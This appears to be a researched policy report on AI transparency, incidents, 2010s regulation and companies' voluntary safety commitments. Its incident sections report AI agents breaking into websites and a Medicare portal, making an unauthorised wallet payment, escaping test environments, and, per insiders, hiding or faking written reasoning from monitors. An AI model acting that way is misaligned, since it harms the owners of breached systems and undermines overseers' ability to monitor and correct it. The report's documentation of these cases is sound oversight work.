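| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |

Meta and OpenAI fell from the top of this group to the bottom. IBM, which joined in 2024, scored 95 in 2025, the highest score so far, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

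The averages for different years are not directly comparable. In 2023 the researchers used only information that was already public. In 2024 they asked 19 companies for reports, and 14 agreed, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Those companies disclosed new information on about 17 questions each, which explains much of the rise. The improvement was real, since the information became public, but the companies released it because they were asked. In 2025 only 7 of 23 companies agreed to provide reports. The researchers also rewrote the questions that year, making several harder and leaving only nine unchanged.

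The choice of companies matters even more for the latest fall. The overall average fell 17 points between the 2024 and 2025 editions, but the average for the nine companies in both fell about 6 points, from about 55 to 49. Most of the overall drop came from replacing five developers that had averaged about 63 with four that averaged about 22. Some of the remaining fall must come from the harder questions.

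Still, several companies disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs no longer gave the size of its training data. OpenAI stopped naming the company whose computers it used, and Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 models. Mistral, a French company that had become known for releasing its models' weights, kept those of its flagship model private.

Companies also disclosed more in some areas. Wan and colleagues found that 8 of the 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft. An earlier study had found that 11 of 16 companies with a commitment on this had published nothing by the end of 2024. IBM and the business software company Writer even disclosed what their models had cost, and IBM's figure was $10 million.

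The total score is a crude guide to what matters for safety, because a question about water use counts as much as one about dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for what goes into a model, but they were among only four companies that tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Google was not among the four, though its total was higher than OpenAI's. No company in the index disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a good result comes from test questions appearing in the training data.

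### Safety or competition?

Developers say that they withhold information to prevent misuse and to protect their business. The two reasons apply to different kinds of information. Publishing the weights of a model that could help make a biological weapon would be dangerous, and publishing the methods behind it might be too. Disclosing how much electricity a company uses seems to pose little danger, but ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the main facts about the environmental impact of training.

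Google gave Wan and colleagues unusually specific reasons for withholding information. It argued that the number of FLOP and parameters together could reveal its approach to competitors and help "bad actors" find weaknesses. It also feared that people who knew its data sources could plant harmful material in them. Both dangers are possible, though the first reason is mainly commercial. Anthropic gave the same standard answer to 27 of the 100 questions, citing only competitive advantage and intellectual property.

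Competition also explains Google DeepMind's six-month delay better than safety does. A dangerous method will usually be just as dangerous six months later, but by then there may be no commercial lead left to protect.

IBM shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business. But it doesn't compete to build the most capable model, so a rival would gain little from its secrets. Its customers are other businesses, which want to know what they are buying. Wan and colleagues attribute the wide range of scores mostly to companies' own choices, though openness is an easier choice for a company with less to lose from it.

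Lawsuits give companies another reason to say little about their data, because a developer that lists its sources may give future plaintiffs evidence. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had used.

Competition explains most of the secrecy about methods and compute, and safety is a good reason to protect some weights and techniques. Neither is a strong argument against sharing this information with a regulator in confidence, because a regulator does not sell competing models, although it could leak what it learns.

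### Incidents that came out late

OpenAI's agents had already acted on outside websites without permission before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Agents working on ordinary search tasks had left some 17,000 or 18,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published the story on 4 September.

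OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident the next day and promised a framework for reporting such events. Its leaders had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026). The European code of practice that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki posts did not clearly count as either. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI had also kept the episode out of an outside investigation of its agents, and that companies must no longer decide for themselves whether to disclose such events.

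OpenAI published its first six reports under the new framework in mid-September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October, its disclosure page listed 19 incidents. Most had happened in May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

In one case from June, an internal model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. OpenAI used another AI model to grade the work, and that model marked some of the resulting answers correct. Training that rewards such answers makes an agent more likely to break in again.

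In another case, on 26 June, a model being tested found access to someone's cryptocurrency wallet online and made a payment from it. OpenAI discovered this in September.

OpenAI learned of three of the four incidents it added in October only in August or September, so a stricter reporting deadline alone could not have led it to disclose them before then. It has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations, which implies that it did not monitor all of them before.

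Such delays harm people outside the company, because the owner of a breached system can't close the gap or check what the intruder took until it knows about the breach. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

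The 19 reports are a minimum, because OpenAI detects the incidents and decides which to publish. They don't show that OpenAI's models are worse than others. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes from test environments. A developer that looks less carefully, or publishes nothing, will have fewer incidents on its public record.

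Outside testers can partly correct for this. The same article describes 19 unauthorised actions that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded during its own cybersecurity tests, most of them taken by Anthropic's Mythos 5. They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. The institute could find these actions only because it had access to the models.

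### Models that nobody outside can use

Outsiders know least about models that a company has not released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed one, "Model 2", in a risk report. Staff were using it heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data, and Anthropic had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company described a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, though smaller than its previous big step. It added that it routinely trains experimental models it doesn't intend to release.

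By November the gap seemed much larger. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others to stop training new ones.

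Anonymous sources may exaggerate, and employees who want a slowdown have a reason to stress the danger. But many sources spoke, from two competing companies, and neither company disputes the main point in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

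Some evidence of what unreleased models can do is also public. In November a mathematician at Anthropic used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The proof, which anyone can check, shows great ability in mathematics. It reveals much less about whether the model would deceive its users or break into other systems, and outsiders cannot test for that.

Even the companies may be losing the ability to track what their models do. Staff monitor models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out before they act. Some of Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. If that is right, a regulator with full access to a company's records would still have an incomplete picture of what its models do.

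### Contracts that silenced former staff

Many of these facts reached the public through employees, but OpenAI once restricted what they could say after they left. Vox reported in May 2024 that departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, estimated that the shares at risk made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

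Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take the shares back. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and released former employees from the promise. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had barred criticism, and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

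Employees still have reasons to be discreet. Ordinary confidentiality clauses protect trade secrets, and many staff own shares that would lose value in a scandal. But some now speak under their own names. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that executives and senior researchers who choose moderate words for the press "express fear privately", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct.

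## Which rules covered AI research in the 2010s?

In the 2010s, many laws applied to particular uses of AI and to the data it learned from, but no agency was responsible for overseeing the research itself. This made it hard to name an authority to act on an employee's public warning about a developer.

### The calls for oversight

Elon Musk made the best-known early request for such an agency. At MIT on 24 October 2014, he guessed that AI was humanity's "biggest existential threat" and said he was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", perhaps national and international, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). Editors chose a more colourful remark for headlines, such as Fortune's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (2014).

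On 15 July 2017, Elon Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a rare case "where we need to be proactive in regulation, instead of reactive", as Morris reported in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (2017).

Musk gave two reasons for regulating AI early. First, regulation normally starts only after many accidents, a public outcry and years of resistance from companies. Musk thought society could survive that delay with cars, aircraft, drugs and food, because those products harm some people, whereas AI might harm everyone. Second, a company that slows down alone will lose to its rivals, and its shareholders will ask why, so somebody has to stop all the companies at once. In the transcript on e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, Musk wants regulators to make developers pause until the regulators are convinced it is safe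 to proceed.

Musk's proposal would require approval before development as well as before sale. It goes further than aviation law, which he offered as a model, because an engineer may design an aircraft without asking the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Musk did not say which systems the regulator should cover or how a developer could prove that a system was safe.

The lawyer Scherer (2016) wrote in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* that AI had so far arisen "in a regulatory vacuum". He meant that very few laws dealt with problems specific to AI, and that almost no court had set a standard for who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. He noted exceptions in a few states, including Nevada, which had laws on self-driving cars and drones.

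Scherer doubted that officials could easily detect dangerous research in advance, and he proposed a milder remedy than Musk's. A new agency would certify AI systems. Companies could still sell uncertified ones but would be strictly liable for any harm, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. Companies with certified systems would have limited liability, which would give developers a reason to seek certification.

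### The case for waiting

In June 2016 the White House asked the public for comments on AI and received 161. Most commenters who discussed regulation thought that broad regulation of AI research or practice "would be inadvisable at this time", according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wanted agencies to adapt existing rules instead.

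This was a consensus among people who chose to submit comments, some of whom had an interest in the outcome. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a selection by a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, includes comments from Google's research company X and the US Chamber of Commerce. The Mercatus Center's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* argued for "permissionless innovation", or letting people try new technology by default. But the main American association of AI researchers also opposed curtailing research over "false perceptions of threat". It did ask the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could still supervise them.

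The White House officials themselves thought that fears about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the best preparation was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety while funding research on the longer-term ones. They also thought machines were very unlikely to match people's general intelligence within 20 years. That forecast matters to their argument, since a government with decades of warning has time to wait. By late 2026, halfway through those 20 years, the forecast looked much too confident.

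Companies were then publishing most of their findings, but the officials noted that if competition made companies more secretive, the government would find it harder to monitor progress and the warning might fail. Still, the officials asked companies for updates without proposing to make them mandatory.

In 2016, a panel of academics and industry researchers for AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI, argued in *Policy and Legal Considerations (Annotated)* that attempts to regulate AI in general "would be misguided". The panel preferred separate rules for each industry because AI has no clear definition and its risks in a car differ from its risks in a bank. *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, endorsed this conclusion, opposing the growing number of scholars who wanted to regulate research and development.

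The panel was open to strict enforcement. AI100's *Guidelines for the Future* cites a study of privacy law in five countries. Companies in Spain and France, which had detailed rules, concentrated on avoiding fines. In Germany and the United States, broader duties, transparency and real enforcement together led companies to hire privacy staff and take more responsibility themselves.

Legislators can get around the difficulty of defining AI by regulating a narrower category, as later laws did when they used compute to define what they covered. The argument about industries is stronger, but it applies only once a system is used in one. A model still in training may later write software, advise patients or do both, and until then no industry's regulator is responsible for it.

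Some opponents of early regulation took the danger seriously. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a 2015 note for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder considering the subject, accepted that advanced AI might cause a global catastrophe. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was one of its two main advisers. The note nevertheless concluded that "advocating for regulation would be premature", because people understood neither the risks nor the policy options well enough. It also treated premature regulation as a possible harm of funding the field, though it guessed that more research would make bad rules less likely.

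GiveWell and Musk disagreed mostly about timing. GiveWell thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, which left time to learn before legislating. Musk expected that a government that waited for clear evidence would act too late. Both positions are reasonable given their assumptions. But GiveWell noted that many researchers in one survey saw a 10% chance of machines doing most human jobs within ten years, which is a high risk of legislating too late.

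### Experiments on people

In the 2010s, several older bodies of law applied to some AI research. The strictest was the Common Rule, the American regulation on research on human subjects, which requires researchers to get approval from an institutional review board and, normally, the subjects' informed consent.

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, funds or specifically regulates. The version then in force, *Protection of Human Subjects* (U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, 2009), defined research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". It defined a human subject as a living person whom the researcher interacted with or obtained identifiable private information about. Studies of existing data were exempt if the data was public or the researcher recorded it without identifying anyone. A university group could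 therefore train a program on public photographs without a full review.

Under the rule, boards were also not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board could protect the volunteers in an AI experiment, but its job did not include assessing how the finished system might affect other people.

The rules that applied to a study depended heavily on who ran it, as a Facebook experiment showed. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the automatically ranked list of friends' posts. It left out some posts with positive words for one group of users and some with negative words for another. The company wanted to know whether emotions spread through the network, and it found that they did, very slightly. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own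 posts.

Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in June 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had both been at Cornell University during the experiment. Many people were angry that Facebook had tried to alter users' moods without asking them. The researchers argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy, but Facebook added the word "research" to that policy only in May 2012, four months after the experiment.

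Cornell's review board had not reviewed the study. It decided that the university's researchers were "not directly engaged" in human subjects research because they had no direct contact with the subjects, according to The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. Social Science Space's *On the ethics of Facebook and drawing the right conclusions* (2014) adds that they had received only anonymised data. The board took a narrow view of their role, since the paper lists both Cornell researchers among the people who designed the experiment.

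Facebook did not need a review board. The journal's editor, Verma (2014), wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that "as a private company Facebook was under no obligation" to follow the Common Rule, but he was concerned that Facebook might not have followed the rule's principles on consent.

James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, law professors at the University of Maryland, complained about the Facebook study to the journal that published it, the federal office for human research and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law (The Laboratorium, *Three Letters About the Facebook Study*, 2014). According to UM Carey Law's *Was Facebook’s Secret Experiment Illegal?*, they also wrote to Maryland's attorney general, arguing that Facebook and the dating site OkCupid had broken state law. Maryland applies the federal rules to research on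 people regardless of who funds it. Both companies denied wrongdoing.

Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* objected that this reading would make very basic experiments illegal in many industries. The worry is fair, since websites constantly test small changes on their users. But Maryland could have distinguished testing a button's colour from trying to change people's moods. No regulator is known to have penalised Facebook for the experiment.

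The contrast between universities and companies was less sharp than it first looked. Grimmelmann later learned that Cornell's promise to the government to apply the Common Rule covered only federally funded research. Many universities reviewed all their studies anyway, under their own policies.

Others had already tried to extend the Common Rule to everyone. *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* (2014) notes that President Clinton was among those who favoured this, but that the prevailing view was that it would be cumbersome, hard to enforce and mostly aimed at low-risk studies. The current regulation, in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, still applies only when a federal agency is involved.

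Facebook announced changes to its research practices in October 2014. Meyer (2014), a bioethicist, was pleased that it would go on publishing at least some of its research despite the backlash against this experiment. The company could easily have decided to stop publishing, because outsiders complained about the experiment only after Facebook had published it.

### Patient records at the Royal Free

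Data protection law applied to both companies and universities. Britain's Data Protection Act 1998 covered any organisation that decided how to use information about identifiable people, including for research.

On 30 September 2015 the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, signed an agreement with Google that let DeepMind process partial records of about 1.6 million patients. The records went back five years, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that would alert doctors when a patient's blood tests suggested acute kidney injury. In April 2016 *New Scientist* published details of the agreement, and the public learned how much data the hospitals were sharing.

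Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) ruled on 3 July 2017 that the Royal Free had broken data protection law. The hospitals had not adequately told patients that DeepMind would use their data to test Streams (ICO, *Royal Free*, 2017). HSF Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017) specifies that these were clinical safety tests. Data protection law therefore applied before Streams was in ordinary use, a stage that many product rules do not cover.

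The ICO asked the Royal Free to establish a legal basis for the project, explain how future trials would respect patients' confidentiality, assess the effect on privacy, and commission an audit that the regulator could publish. It did not fine the hospitals. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017) points out that a fine required a breach likely to cause "substantial damage or substantial distress", which would have been hard to show.

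The ICO found against the hospitals, not DeepMind, though people often cite the case as a ruling against the company. According to IAPP's *UK ICO rules NHS AI deal violates data protection law*, an independent review concluded that DeepMind had not broken the law because it was a "processor", which handles data on another organisation's instructions, and not a "controller", which decides what to do with it. The 1998 Act put its duties on controllers. Streams also used a fixed formula from the National Health Service, not machine learning. Although the case was not a judgment on AI research, it shows that general law could interrupt an AI company's access to data.

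The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) closed part of this gap when it took effect in May 2018. It gave data processors their own duties and covered foreign companies that offered services to people in Europe. An organisation planning a high-risk use of personal data had to assess the dangers first and consult the regulator if it could not reduce them enough. ICO's *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019) noted that the Royal Free's undertaking extended to the new law.

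The maximum fine also rose, from £500,000 under the 1998 Act to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue under the GDPR. For Google's parent in 2018, that would have been about $5.5 billion. France's regulator fined Google €50 million in January 2019, though this was for how it handled data for personalised advertising.

The GDPR had two large limits as a way to oversee AI research. Its rules on reusing personal data were looser for scientific research, including privately funded research, if the researchers took suitable precautions. It also applied only to information about people, so a developer training a model on computer games or chemical formulas could ignore it, however dangerous the model became.

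### Cars, drones and medical devices

Regulators of physical products had more power to stop a test. From September 2014, California required a permit to test a self-driving car on public roads. Permit holders had to report crashes and how often a human driver took over. In December 2016 Uber started testing in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that its cars did not need one because a person sat behind the wheel. Within a week, California cancelled the cars' registrations.

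Uber moved its self-driving test cars from California to Arizona, which did not require a permit to test them. In March 2018, one of its test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. AI100 had warned that strict rules might drive innovation to other jurisdictions, and in this case the risk to the public moved too. California's rule was effective within the state, but Uber could avoid it by testing in Arizona.

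Federal rules mostly applied later, when a manufacturer sold a car. American manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and the government can order a recall. In September 2016 the Department of Transportation issued guidance asking developers of self-driving cars for a 15-point safety assessment, but submitting one was voluntary.

The FAA was stricter. Its August 2016 rule allowed commercial flights of drones under 55 pounds, but only in daylight, normally no higher than 400 feet, and within sight of a licensed operator. According to the White House report, the FAA had not yet announced a clear path to fully autonomous flight. An engineer could still train a program to fly a simulated drone without the agency's permission.

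Similarly, in medicine, the FDA controlled the sale of devices that detect disease from images and had powers over trials of them, but a developer did not need its permission to train a program on stored images. Google therefore needed no approval to build its breast-screening system. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to detect a disease from images without a doctor interpreting them. It looks for eye damage caused by diabetes, and its maker had tested it on 900 patients.

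### Consumer protection and exports

The FTC can act against any "unfair or deceptive" business practice, which can include how a company trains a model. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition from 2017 to 2019. The FTC accused it of misleading customers about face recognition and about deleting their photos. In a settlement announced in January 2021, Everalbum agreed to delete the models it had built with the pictures.

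Losing a model can harm a developer far more than losing the data. But the FTC acted years after the training began, and its case depended on what Everalbum had told customers. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, and it had little basis for acting against a developer that made no promises and used no customers' data.

Export controls came closer to prior approval, because a company needs a licence to send certain goods and technical information abroad. Giving controlled information to a foreign employee inside the United States can also count as an export. But the rules exclude published information, most published software, and fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. A company could therefore post a new training method online without a licence, but might have needed one to email the same method privately to a foreign laboratory if the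 technology was on the control list.

The export-control exception for published work protects academic freedom, and in the 2010s it covered much of the leading AI work. In October 2019 the US government restricted exports to several Chinese AI companies, including iFlytek and SenseTime. They could still download TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, because Google had published it.

### What a company could do in 2016

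For each stage, the table shows how far a self-funded American company with no government contracts could go in 2016.

| Stage | What it could do without asking or telling anyone | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Try any method, then publish it or keep it secret | Some state law on human subjects, which nobody enforced against Facebook |
| Training | Train a model of any size on public data | Privacy law for some personal data, and possible copyright suits |
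| Testing | Test any ability on its own computers | Road permits in some states, drone rules, rules for trials on patients |
| Internal use | Use any model in its own work | General law, such as the ban on breaking into other people's computers |
| Release | Publish most models or sell access to them | Consumer protection, liability for harm, some export licences |
| Application | Put AI into most kinds of software | Approval for many medical devices, safety standards for cars |

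DeepMind, a British company, trained AlphaGo on games that strong players had played online and then on games the program played against itself. No AI regulator had to approve any step.

A rule is effective if it covers the right actor and stage, changes conduct, allows outside checks and penalizes breaches. Some of these rules passed that test. California's permits met all four conditions within the state, and so did FDA approval for the devices that needed it. For training and internal use, no rule met the first condition. None limited how capable a model could be or required its developer to report what it could do, so outsiders had nothing to check and there was no breach to punish. Companies could still be held liable, but only after somebody had suffered harm and could trace it to the company.

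This freedom did little damage at the time. The best systems of 2016 could play Go, label photographs and translate text, and they could seldom hurt anyone unless somebody used them in a car, a hospital or another setting that already had rules. The White House officials were right that adapting those rules would deal with most of the dangers they could see. But the adapted rules would not have covered an in-house test like the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face ten years later.

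## Have the companies' own promises restrained them?

The law left frontier research mostly unregulated, but the companies promised to restrain themselves. From 2014 they announced ethics boards, principles, tests and audits, and they were still signing new commitments in late 2026.

### How a promise could work

Breaking a voluntary commitment carries no legal penalty of its own, so a company needs other reasons to keep one. Customers, investors and recruits may avoid a company that breaks its word. Employees can protest or leave, and they are hard to replace because few people can do their work. A company may also keep a promise hoping to persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary, or to have a better defence if someone sues.

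By autumn 2026 the companies had reason to worry about lawsuits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic warned future shareholders of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that OpenAI faced a class action over the breach at Hugging Face. Some people want to increase this pressure by making developers strictly liable for harm. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that this might not work and could curtail open-source development.

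A promise has restrained a company only if the company gave up something it wanted in order to keep it. A promise to test models doesn't restrain a company that would have tested them anyway. A cancelled release is better evidence of restraint, as is a delay that lets a rival get ahead. What the company does once a promise becomes inconvenient also matters, because rewriting the promise is usually easier than keeping it.

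### Ethics boards and principles

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised the founders an ethics board, but it never published the members' names. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, a board member, describes a single meeting, held at SpaceX, which convinced Musk that the board was useless. Outsiders could not tell whether the board had ever objected to anything.

DeepMind's health division was more open. In 2016 it appointed a panel of unpaid outside reviewers, who published critical annual reports. The panel ended after Google announced in November 2018 that it would take over the division.

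In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI to develop good practice with charities and academics. The Partnership publishes guidance but cannot punish members that ignore it. Access Now, a digital rights group, left in 2020, saying it had seen no sign that membership had changed the companies' attitudes.

The Future of Life Institute held a conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, California, where participants agreed on 23 principles. One was that developers should cooperate so that competition would not lead them to cut corners on safety. Hassabis, Altman, Sutskever and Musk all signed, but as individuals, and the principles did not specify what any company had to do. Biologists had met at the same place in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, and the NIH later enforced their recommendations through its grant conditions, but no comparable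 funder enforced the AI principles.

Google tried again on 26 March 2019 with an eight-person outside council that was to meet four times a year and advise on difficult uses of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

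OpenAI's nonprofit board had far more power than any of these bodies, since it could dismiss the chief executive. When it dismissed Altman in November 2023, employees and investors forced it to take him back within days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the dismissal concluded that the board had acted because of a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

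The crisis is therefore weak evidence about how the board would have handled a dangerous model, but much better evidence about who held power at the company. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Pressure from employees, which had ended Google's part in Project Maven, also brought down Google's council and defeated OpenAI's board. Employees can restrain a company, but they may just as well oppose the people trying to oversee it.

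### The White House and Seoul commitments

After ChatGPT's release, governments began asking AI companies for promises. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, with some help from outsiders, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to publish reports on each significant new model. Most of these commitments concerned release, so a company could train a model and use it internally without breaking the promise about testing.

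The commitments made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies signed, including China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level at which it would consider a risk intolerable. In the extreme case, if it could not keep a risk below that level, it promised not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all". This promise covered training as well as release, but each company set its own limits.

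Some companies failed to keep even the simple commitments. xAI published only a draft of its framework by the deadline and finished it in August 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 without a safety report, and published a short one about three weeks later. Google said the March release had been experimental.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work out how to control superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported later that month that the team had never received anything close to that amount.

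### From a test to a safeguard

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how the policy worked.

The policy listed abilities that would require stronger protection. One was the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. To test for this, Anthropic gave volunteers two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 scored 63%. The margin of error was about 13 points for each group, so the true effect could have been considerably smaller or larger.

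Anthropic was not sure that Opus 4 had crossed the line but could not rule it out, so it applied the next level of safeguards as a precaution and released the model the same day. Separate programs checked conversations for help with such weapons and blocked it, and the company tightened security around the model's weights.

The framework changed what Anthropic did. The checking programs use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions, so a company thinking only of its customers might have left them out. But Anthropic designed the test, interpreted the result and wrote the standard. About a week before the release, it narrowed the security requirement to exclude theft by employees with access to the systems that handle the weights.

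### How outsiders scored the companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The companies averaged just over 50% overall, but only 17% on protecting model weights.

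A company that kept a promise without saying so got no credit, so actual compliance may be higher than these scores suggest. This matters most for security, where companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. Still, the public gets little reassurance from promises that nobody can check.

Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve companies that had published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, measures, reduces and assigns responsibility for risks. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Almost none of the companies had put a number on the risk they would accept or specified which AI abilities would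 make them pause development.

Low scores on such a rubric partly reflect how young the field is. Nobody can calculate the chance that a model will help cause a pandemic the way an engineer calculates the chance that a pump will fail. But the companies promised in Seoul to define intolerable risks, and a vague definition lets them decide afterwards whether they have met it.

The Future of Life Institute's twice-yearly AI Safety Index grades companies' conduct more broadly. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or D-. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven outside experts graded nine companies for the July 2026 edition. Anthropic led in five of the six areas, though the experts criticised its "questionable military engagements". AFP's *Global AI industry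 falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that the industry as a whole failed on "existential" threats.

The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so it has an interest in low grades, although it leaves the grading to outsiders. Letter grades also depend heavily on judgement. The companies' ranking is more reliable than the grades and is broadly consistent with the other evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have done more than their competitors.

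### Weakened promises and withheld models

The companies have weakened the wording of their promises in several important places. Google withdrew its weapons pledge publicly in 2025, but NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) describes a review that found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the situation had changed, announce the decision and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully add to the danger.

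Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. TIME reported that the company had dropped from its policy a promise not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic promised instead to publish regular risk reports, such as the one that disclosed "Model 2" in August.

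Kaplan's argument is reasonable if a pause by Anthropic would only hand the lead to a less careful company. But this was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A promise to stop is only useful when a company has a strong reason to continue, and competition creates that reason. Both revisions suggest that a company will not hold itself to a strict limit for long unless its rivals face the same limit.

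Companies have also held models back. Early cases were GPT-2 and the first Claude. In 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. At first only a small group of trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks, could use it, and Anthropic added another 150 organisations in June, according to Fortune (2026). On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Altman said the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

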